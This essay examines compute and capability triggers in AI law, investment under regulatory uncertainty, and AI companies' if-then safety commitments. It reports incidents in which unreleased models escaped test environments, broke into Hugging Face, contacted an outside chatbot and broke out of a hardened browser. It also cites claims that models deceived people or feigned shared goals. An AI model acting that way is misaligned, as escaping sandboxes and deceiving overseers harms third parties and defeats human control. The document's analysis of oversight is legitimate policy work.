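# Capability and Compute Triggers Written in Advance: Can They Make AI Law Both Adaptive and Predictable for Investors?

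## The conflict between stable rules and fast-changing AI, and the proposed answer

Some laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) set a condition in advance, such as a certain amount of computing power or a dangerous ability, and place stricter duties on a developer once its model meets that condition. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind. Several of the largest AI companies have made similar promises, called if-then commitments, about their own models. Supporters expect this design to make the law both adaptable and predictable, two goals that usually conflict. The law would respond to technical progress without new legislation each time, and firms and the investors who pay for their data centres would know years ahead which duties will apply and when.

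A legislature that wants to regulate a young technology must decide when to act. If it acts early, it knows little and may write rules that don't fit the technology as it later develops. This nearly happened with the European Union's AI Act. Its first draft, of April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose (health care, education, policing) and set duties for each purpose according to its risk. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no single purpose, since the same model could suggest a diagnosis, write a poem or produce software. The legislators had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024, and they could do so fairly easily only because the text was still a draft.

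Acting late also has risks. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, an essay calling for a new kind of statute, Penn State law professor Martin Skladany argues that a harm already under way is harder to stop because more people and firms depend on whatever causes it. By then, he argues, the technology may also have made a few people rich enough to control how the rules are written. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes law lagging behind technology as the classic pattern and adds that new technologies can carry unlikely but extreme risks. If one of those risks materializes before a rule is in place, adopting the rule afterward may be useless.

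Loose rules that change as often as the technology does would keep AI law up to date, but at investors' expense. Much of what a firm spends on a new product cannot be recovered if next year's rule makes the product unsaleable, and the firm knows this when it decides whether to spend. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, concluded that a government that wants to stimulate investment may achieve more through stable and credible policy than through tax incentives or interest rates.

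### A law passed now that tightens later

Skladany proposes that legislatures pass laws now whose stricter parts take effect only when AI reaches a stated point. He borrows the idea of a decision tree from machine learning. A legislature would write one set of measures for the case in which AI destroys jobs (higher unemployment benefits, heavier taxes on the rich) and another for the case in which it creates them, and the set that matched what happened would apply. For duties on the models themselves, he prefers triggers and sliding scales because he expects models to keep getting more powerful. For example, a ban on training models on material about human behavioural weaknesses would begin once AI reached a predetermined benchmark, and access to models for biological research would narrow as the models improved.

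Much of Skladany's case is that legislators would no longer have to guess which course AI will take before they act. He also argues that companies would gain legal clarity, because a laboratory would know in advance how its obligations will change depending on what it does. The companies' own if-then commitments have the same structure, but he finds them insufficient because they do not cover every laboratory, carry no penalties and leave each company to judge what is safe enough.

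The essay proposes a method but gives no threshold for any of its triggers, and it relies on a general article from the World Economic Forum for the economic benefits of stable regulation. Skladany also writes that legislators could always change the adaptive rules in response to technological developments or social change. That makes the proposal safer for the public but less dependable for anyone who has built a data centre relying on it.

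In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Amsterdam law professor Thibault Schrepel (2025) used fourteen criteria to examine how well eight digital laws, adopted by the European Union between 2022 and 2024, can adapt. The laws provide for plenty of monitoring and periodic review, but he found almost nothing that compels anyone to act on the results. Six of the eight rely on phrases such as "where appropriate", and in all eight only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can start a revision. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs and new risks among the grounds for revising it, but the Commission has no duty to propose changes on those grounds.

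Schrepel wants the law to adapt more, but warns that letting an authority change it whenever the technology changes threatens legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. It also allows arbitrary enforcement. Rules that follow a fast-changing market too closely could leave firms unable to plan. He proposes setting and publishing the conditions and procedure for changing the law in advance, so that firms can foresee which indicator will trigger a revision and how it will proceed.

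Schrepel's indicators set off a review, which can end in a stricter rule, a milder one or none, whereas Skladany's triggers set off a duty that is already written, so an investor can read it in advance.

### Triggers, thresholds and proxies

A trigger is a condition, named in advance in a law or commitment, that activates a stated duty or power when it is met. The threshold is the value of a measure at which this happens. For example, if a statute imposes reporting duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the trigger is exceeding that amount and the threshold is 10^26. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that legislators write the totals as powers of ten. The European Union chose 10^25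 and the American states chose 10^26, ten times as much.

Legislators use training compute as a measurable proxy for danger, reasoning that models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate this number before training begins. A capability threshold is closer to the real concern because it refers to what the model can do, such as giving a novice working help with a biological weapon, but someone has to design the test, run it and judge the result. Measures that capture danger more directly therefore tend to make it harder for a firm to predict where its next model will fall.

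Triggers can also be automatic or discretionary. An automatic trigger takes effect without an official's decision, while a discretionary one requires an official to find that the condition holds or choose to act on it. Skladany wants laws that tighten automatically, while the revision clause in the AI Act is discretionary. Firms can foresee an automatic trigger more easily, and officials cannot delay it under pressure. But it also takes effect when the proxy no longer tracks the danger and a sensible official would have held back.

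Even an exact trigger can activate a vague duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places legal requirements on a scale from principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to rules, such as a duty to test a model by a prescribed protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave developers less sure what will satisfy the regulator. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, the paper advises governments to begin mostly with principles under close oversight and move towards rules as knowledge grows. A statute could therefore use a precise number of computing operations to trigger a loosely worded principle. Investors would then know exactly which models the duty covers but have only a rough idea of what compliance will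 cost.

### Content, timing and survival

Regulatory uncertainty means that a firm does not know which rules will apply over the life of its investment. It covers at least three separate worries. A firm may not know what a rule will be, may not know when a trigger will bring it into force, or may doubt that it will survive the next election or scandal. Economists and lobbyists tend to treat these as one problem, but the strength of the case for triggers depends on which worry they mean.

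Writing a trigger into law mainly addresses uncertainty about what the law will require. The strict duties are already in the statute, so a firm can estimate their cost before it invests.

Triggers written in advance still leave some uncertainty about when duties will begin, and how much depends on what the trigger measures. A developer decides how much compute to use, so a compute trigger leaves it little doubt about the timing. With a capability trigger, the developer may have to build the model to find out whether the duties apply. Under Skladany's employment triggers, the timing depends on the number of jobs in a country, which no single company controls, and investors learn the figure on the same day as everyone else.

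Uncertainty about survival is the worry that a trigger addresses least. Any parliament that can pass a threshold can move it.

### The value of waiting

In the standard theory, uncertainty can reduce investment even when good surprises are as likely as bad ones, because the owner of a large project cannot recover the money and can usually postpone the decision. Pindyck illustrates this with a factory that costs 800 dollars and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 100 dollars today. Next year the price will move to 150 or 50 dollars, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected value of 300 dollars after costs, so the usual business-school rule is to go ahead. But waiting a year and building only if the price has risen has an expected value of 386 dollars today. The extra 86 dollars is the value of waiting, and it comes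 entirely from avoiding the factory that would have lost money. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later developed the theory in a textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) had already stated the general condition. A firm should invest at once only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the coming period will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Only possible bad news matters, because after good news the firm would be happy to have invested anyway. The result does not depend on the firm disliking risk. It also implies that uncertainty gives no reason to wait if time will not soon reduce it, which bears directly on triggers.

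For example, a firm is considering whether to spend 100 on a new AI model. The model will return 150 under light duties and 70 under strict duties, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value of investing now is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 70 − 100 = 10.

In the first case, parliament will decide within the year which duties to impose. If the firm waits, it will invest only if the duties are light, and then gain 50. At an interest rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth (0.5 × 50)/1.1 today, or about 22.7, so the firm waits.

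Now suppose that parliament has already passed a trigger that imposes strict duties if the firm's own model turns out to have a dangerous capability. The odds and the sums are the same as before. But the firm would learn nothing by waiting a year, because it must build the model to find out whether the duties will apply. Waiting would only delay the same investment, lowering its value from 10 to 10/1.1, or about 9.1, so the firm invests now.

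This is the best argument for triggers from an investor's side, and it holds even though a trigger does not make strict duties cheaper or less likely. The trigger changes only where the missing information comes from. By contrast, a law that merely schedules a review gives firms a reason to hold their money until the review date, when the uncertainty will end.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of them fragile. One is that the firm learns nothing from others. If a competitor builds a similar model first and the authorities find it dangerous, a firm that waited learns this without paying to build the model itself. In the example, a one-in-fifteen chance of learning the answer within the year already makes waiting as attractive as investing, because a year's delay costs the firm only 0.9. The same is true if the firm sees a one-in-fifteen chance that parliament will reopen the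 law and settle the matter within the year. Employment triggers like Skladany's violate the assumption completely, because the statistics are published whether or not the firm has built anything.

Delay may also cost much more than a year's interest. Pindyck gives the example of a market with room for only one firm, where a competitor is about to enter. If waiting carries a 56 percent chance of losing the market, the firm in the example is indifferent between investing and waiting even while parliament deliberates, and at any higher chance it invests. Competition also strengthens the case for investing under a trigger. Without competition, waiting is better once the chance of learning something within the year exceeds one in fifteen. With a 30 percent chance of losing the market, that threshold rises to about 38 percent.

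The example also assumes that the developer spends all the money at once and cannot recover any of it. Pindyck observes that computers keep some resale value, though well below their purchase price. The developer cannot recover what it spends on electricity and engineers' time for a training run. But a developer can divide its spending. If it could learn how the full model will behave by first spending 10 of the 100 on a small version, it would spend the other 90 only if the results were good, and the plan would be worth about 20 (ignoring interest). So a capability trigger may lead developers to make small investments earlier but hold back large ones until they have the test results.

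The example also assumes that the gamble is worth taking. If the return under strict duties is 40 instead of 70, investing before knowing which duties will apply is worth −5, so under the trigger the firm never builds. If parliament is still undecided, the firm waits and builds only in the half of cases where light duties win, so the prospect is still worth 22.7. A firm can benefit from political uncertainty if the uncertainty is resolved before the firm has to spend its money. Where the duties are very costly, a firm might reasonably prefer an undecided parliament to a clear rule that depends on the outcome of its own experiment.

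### Keeping the promise after the money is spent

The arithmetic depends on parliament leaving the trigger alone. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even a well-meaning government may not. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem. For example, the promise of a patent monopoly encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain from cancelling the patent and letting everyone copy it. Inventors can foresee this, so the promise works only if something prevents the government from breaking it.

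The AI firm faces the same difficulty. Before the firm invests, parliament wants the model built and promises light duties below a threshold. Once the firm has spent its 100, parliament can impose the strict duties anyway, and the firm will keep operating because a return of 70 is better than none. Parliament therefore seems to gain extra safety without losing the model. The firm foresees this. If it is sure that parliament will tighten the duties, it expects to lose 30 and does not invest. In the example, it will invest only if it thinks the chance of light duties is at least 37.5 percent.

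A government may also be tempted to be lenient. If it has promised strict duties for dangerous models, it may find, when a domestic company's model crosses the threshold, that it values the jobs or the lead over foreign rivals more than it expected. Investors would welcome leniency, but the people the duties were meant to protect would not.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was pre-commitment, which means binding oneself now to a future action so that others can rely on it. An automatic trigger partly achieves this, because no official has to choose whether to apply the rule, and a government that wants to depart from it must amend the law in public. But the legislature can still amend the law, so an ordinary statute makes the promise harder to break without making it binding. How much harder depends on the constitution, the courts and the politics of the day.

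Making the commitment to these triggers stronger has a drawback. Legislators set AI thresholds while they know little, and some of those thresholds will turn out to be wrong. If parliament could not correct them, investors would have certainty, but the law would lose the responsiveness that triggers were supposed to provide.

### What studies of policy uncertainty have found

The theory predicts that firms hold back when policy is unsettled. Testing this requires a measure of policy uncertainty, and Baker, Bloom and Davis built the best-known one in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). They counted, month by month, the articles in ten leading American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and at least one policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". They divided the count by each paper's total articles and scaled the series to average 100 from 1985 to 2009. To check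 the method, students read 12,000 articles, and the index built from their judgements correlated closely with the computer-generated one (0.86 in quarterly data).

Baker and colleagues tested whether firms that rely more on sales to the government cut investment more when the index rose. They used federal contract records to estimate the share of revenue that each of about 21,600 listed American firms earned from such sales between 1985 and 2012. Their statistical model controls for lasting differences between firms and for shocks that hit all firms together, so a general recession cannot by itself produce the result. Between 2006 and 2012 the index rose by 135 percent. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the federal government, the estimates imply that a rise of this size causes a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median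 rate of 4.2 percent. Sales growth showed no statistically significant fall, which fits the theory that firms postpone decisions they cannot reverse and carry on with the rest.

This result bears on AI law only indirectly, because selling to the government differs from being subject to its rules. Baker and colleagues also built narrower indexes for health care and for financial regulation, which offer a closer comparison. Firms in each of those industries invested less when uncertainty about their own field rose. The implied fall between 2006 and 2012 was 2.9 percent for health care and modest elsewhere. Uncertainty over financial regulation had a clearer effect on the volatility of financial firms' share prices. These firms sell almost nothing to the government, so Baker and colleagues attribute the effect to regulation.

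Baker and colleagues also estimated how investment and output across the whole economy usually move after the index jumps. A rise of 90 points, roughly the difference between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012, came before a fall of about 6 percent in total investment and 1.1 percent in industrial production. This evidence is weaker, and they do not claim that it proves causation. Governments often change policy because the economy is in trouble, so uncertainty and falling investment may share a cause. When they added an index of consumer confidence, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by a third to a half, which suggests that ordinary bad news explains some of the apparent effect of uncertainty.

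Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, applied an earlier version of the same index to company investment and found a strong negative relationship. According to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), a doubling of the index is associated with quarterly investment rates that are on average 8.7 percent lower, and the effect can last up to eight quarters. Gulen attributed almost one third of the 32 percent fall in investment around the financial crisis, or roughly ten percentage points, to policy uncertainty. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, an editorial for the journal that published the study, mentions a decline of up to one third, which matches the whole fall rather than the part Gulen attributed to policy uncertainty.

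Gulen and Ion found a significantly stronger effect among firms whose investments are harder to reverse. This difference is more telling than the average effect because the theory of waiting predicts it, while general pessimism would not obviously produce it. Their version of the index counted federal tax provisions that were due to expire, along with newspaper articles and disagreement among forecasters. A rule with a set end date therefore raised measured uncertainty, presumably because firms knew the date but could not know whether Congress would renew the rule.

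These studies support the general claim that unsettled policy delays investment, especially when the money is hard to recover. They do not test triggers, because neither compares firms under laws with thresholds set in advance to firms under ordinary laws. Both also appeared years before the first AI laws of this type. The newspaper index combines doubts about who will decide, what they will decide, when, and with what effect, so it cannot separate uncertainty about what a rule will contain from uncertainty about whether it will last.

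AI companies' public statements suggest that they want rules. Skladany cites repeated calls for regulation by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and similar requests by Sam Altman of OpenAI, including one before Congress. However, such requests are weak evidence about investment because they do not show what the companies would have spent without regulation.

Schuett and colleagues explicitly assume the contrary. Their advice to begin with broad principles presumes, among other things, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and they accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. They may be right about the leading laboratories, because a developer with close rivals loses a lot by waiting. Skladany reports that many engineers already admit to neglecting safeguards for fear of falling behind. Such firms will probably build whether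 or not the rules are clear. The investors most likely to value a written trigger are those who lose little by waiting, such as the owner of a prospective data centre site who has no close competitor.

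## AI companies' own if-then safety commitments

The longest record of capability triggers in AI comes from companies' voluntary promises. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute.

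### Karnofsky's scheme

The scheme starts from a tripwire, the capability that activates the promise. In Karnofsky's main example, a model reaches the tripwire if it could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction with a substantial chance of success (for instance, more than 10 percent). He imagines a novice with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise.

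Developers can't directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because that would mean asking volunteers to build and release the weapon. Instead, volunteers could attempt similar laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, some with the model's help and some without. Human experts could also play the part of a future model in a chat with novices, and testers could turn the transcripts into questions for real models. Most tests in 2024 were simpler, such as chemistry and biology questions much easier than the real task. A model that fails them would probably make a poor adviser, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model could help with the real task. Karnofsky therefore wants a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

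The example requires two safeguards. The first must reliably stop even determined users from getting the dangerous advice out of the model. The second must make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A team of testers tries to break the first safeguard, and the developer accepts it only if they fail.

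A developer that cannot provide both safeguards must not release or even store the model. Karnofsky expects this to mean pausing development once warning signs appear.

People can accept the promise whether they think such a model is imminent or will never exist, because a company whose models stay harmless pays for little beyond testing. Karnofsky also expects the promise to help companies plan. A company that predicts it will reach the tripwire in three years knows its security team must be ready by then.

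### From one policy to sixteen promises

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the safety levels of biological laboratories. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures.

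The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended the same design to other developers. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated risks from low to critical. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, but promised less than the other two companies. It named dangerous capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it could halt work or adopt extra protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

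At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their AI models. Each company would state the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies set their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the published policies by the non-profit evaluator METR, lists conditions for halting development among the shared elements.

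### Safeguards before proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" around the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

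OpenAI took a similar approach to the risk of hacking. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. In both cases the safeguards start when the developer can no longer rule the capability out, which may be well before anyone shows that a model has it. This provides the buffer Karnofsky wanted and makes the public safer. But to predict when the safeguards will start, an investor must predict when tests will no longer rule the capability out, which depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model.

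Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard must stop. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a technique for bypassing the safeguards than from theft of the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the company changed the standard shortly before having to meet it.

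### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had already made its policy less exact in October 2024. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support such a precise number. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards, because it concluded that the level it had first chosen did not justify them. The revision added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

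Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of February 2026, changed the policy's central promise. Anthropic now lists safeguards that it plans to provide whatever its rivals do. It recommends a more demanding set to the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Several news outlets reported that the promise to pause was gone, but an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still contains a conditional promise to delay.

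Under the appendix, Anthropic will delay a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

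Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. A model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger the promise to delay. For that danger, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, while recommending to the industry a higher standard that would stop even well-funded attackers.

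If a rival is about as advanced as Anthropic and takes few precautions, neither condition for delay holds. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but it has not promised to. A binding promise would matter most in this situation, because competition is what would make a pause hurt the company most. The conditions also depend on facts about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold, and its investors will know even less.

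Anthropic's main reason is that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly and that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also says it may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

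Critics replied that the promise was meant to withstand competitive pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by laboratories worthless.

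Anthropic's defence has some force, because the 2023 policy assumed that governments would join in by the time the hardest safeguards were due. But the problem Kydland and Prescott described can arise even when a company acts in good faith. A promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping has become costly, and Anthropic rewrote its promise before reaching the levels where it expected the costs to be highest.

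Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks rivals already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. Outsiders will therefore know more about what Anthropic is doing, even though the company has committed to less.

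Anthropic's policy is too unstable for anyone to plan around in detail. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them between April and July 2026. It adjusted the threshold for automated research in April and again in July, saying the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The board can approve a new version that takes effect the day the company publishes it.

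OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier made their commitments depend partly on what rivals did. In the second version of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed it to weaken safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI announced the change and remained more protective than that competitor. Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses for early commitments because he thought careful companies should not have to fall behind reckless ones. Google DeepMind also tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models.

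### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigations. *Preparedness Framework v2*, of April 2025, instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. The old score already gave credit for mitigations, so the change is smaller than it looks, but the new wording makes it clearer that development can continue after a model crosses the highest threshold. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

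The rule had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

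By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take control of the host computer.

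OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning, and restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. It judged the safeguards sufficient partly because Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Astra never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of runs.

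This was a working if-then commitment. A capability finding led to delay, extra safeguards and restricted access, and OpenAI published figures that outsiders could criticize. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, acknowledged that OpenAI had disclosed an unusual amount, but objected that the company had set the "Critical" threshold and the scale itself, and that it alone had assessed the model against that threshold. In November OpenAI began a trial in which METR and three other outside organisations evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

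The episode also shows that people could predict little from the written trigger about what complying with it would require. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. Nobody could have worked out that figure from a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the restrictions also block some defensive security work by legitimate users.

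An accident, however, caused much of the summer's delay. In July another unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A trigger that depends on the developer's estimate of a capability fails in this way when the estimate is too low, because the developer then also omits the precautions that would have revealed the mistake.

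OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds a different kind of trigger by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had cut its research systems off from the internet after the Hugging Face break-in, but the isolation failed on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks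 in two independent layers.

A review at every stage is easier to foresee than a capability trigger because every model must pass through it. Its result is harder to predict, since OpenAI decides how much evidence of safety is enough and may stop training or withhold a model that falls short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes the full structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

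### Why capability is hard to use as a legal trigger

A company can add safeguards as a precaution when a test result is unclear, but a regulator that imposes a duty on a developer may have to show a court that the condition for that duty has been met. The "zone of ambiguity" around a threshold gives the developer many grounds to dispute this.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Karnofsky points out that a model may show a dangerous ability only after different prompting, further training or access to better tools. For example, ARC Prize results from November 2026, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, show a large difference between two setups of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. A statute with an 80 percent threshold would have covered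 the model only if it prescribed the adapted setup. If it prescribed neither, developers would have a reason to choose the setup that gave the lower score, even if no model deliberately underperformed.

A high score can also be misleading, because the model may have memorized the answers. OpenAI built its newer hacking test for this reason. No finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, and Karnofsky accepts that developers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. A law that applies only after a model is proven dangerous could therefore take effect too late. Requiring developers to prove safety instead might bring almost every advanced model under the law.

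The tests can be dangerous too. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. The company had reduced its safeguards to measure the full risk, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A legal duty to test for such abilities would also need to regulate the test environment.

Benchmark triggers may also give very little notice. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent, although people could solve all of its puzzles. The 70.3 percent result came eight months later. A developer that took the March scores to mean a 50 percent threshold was years away would have been wrong, and eight months is short compared with the time needed to build a large data centre. The benchmark does not measure danger, and abilities that need laboratory work may improve more slowly. But a buffer of a few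 percentage points would give little warning on a test where scores rise this fast.

Some critics go further in response to this speed and propose "retroactive" if-then commitments. Companies would ask what triggers they would have written a few years ago and act as if they had. The critics argue that in 2020 a sensible person might have promised to pause if AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done this or come close, they say, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on remedies and the companies have put them in place. They would require a pause even if it were unclear whether a model had crossed the line, because they consider possible danger reason enough.

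The proposal guards against the temptation to redefine a threshold whenever a model approaches it. But its supporters choose the hypothetical commitment after seeing the results, and someone writing in 2020 might have chosen a different one. Early thresholds can also be wrong, as Anthropic concluded about the threshold for self-copying models. A retroactive trigger would be worse for investors than no trigger, because they could not have read it before investing.

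### Prototypes for law

Karnofsky defended voluntary promises as prototypes for regulation. Companies would find out which tests and safeguards work, auditors and standards bodies would refine them, and regulators could turn the proven ones into law, perhaps as soon as two years later. He wrote that the promises alone would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose themselves.

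Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. The AI newsletter Transformer recommended this approach in 2024, arguing that companies under competitive pressure ignore promises that nobody enforces, but that too little was known about dangerous capabilities for legislators to write specific triggers themselves.

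Anthropic's revision is strong evidence for Skladany's objection that such promises bind only volunteers and carry no penalty. Anthropic's explanation also supports him, because the company now argues that outside bodies should govern all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. But his objection does not refute Karnofsky's case, since legislators can learn from a prototype even if its maker abandons it.

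The companies' experience so far supports Skladany's call for binding law more than the form he prefers. Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards feasible at reasonable cost, and OpenAI was able to monitor its strongest models, so legislators have working examples of what a strict duty could require. The triggers worked less well. Anthropic gave up on tests fixed in advance and came to regard detailed lists of controls for future models as too rigid, preferring to ask developers for a convincing argument that their models are safe. A law based on that experience could respond to dangers nobody had listed, but a firm would learn whether its argument was good enough only after building the model.

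## The European Union's compute threshold for general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, the threshold of 10^25 operations is only evidence of what a model can do, and the European Commission can depart from it in several ways. This makes the threshold harder to plan around, even though developers choose their training compute in advance.

### A comparison with a number attached

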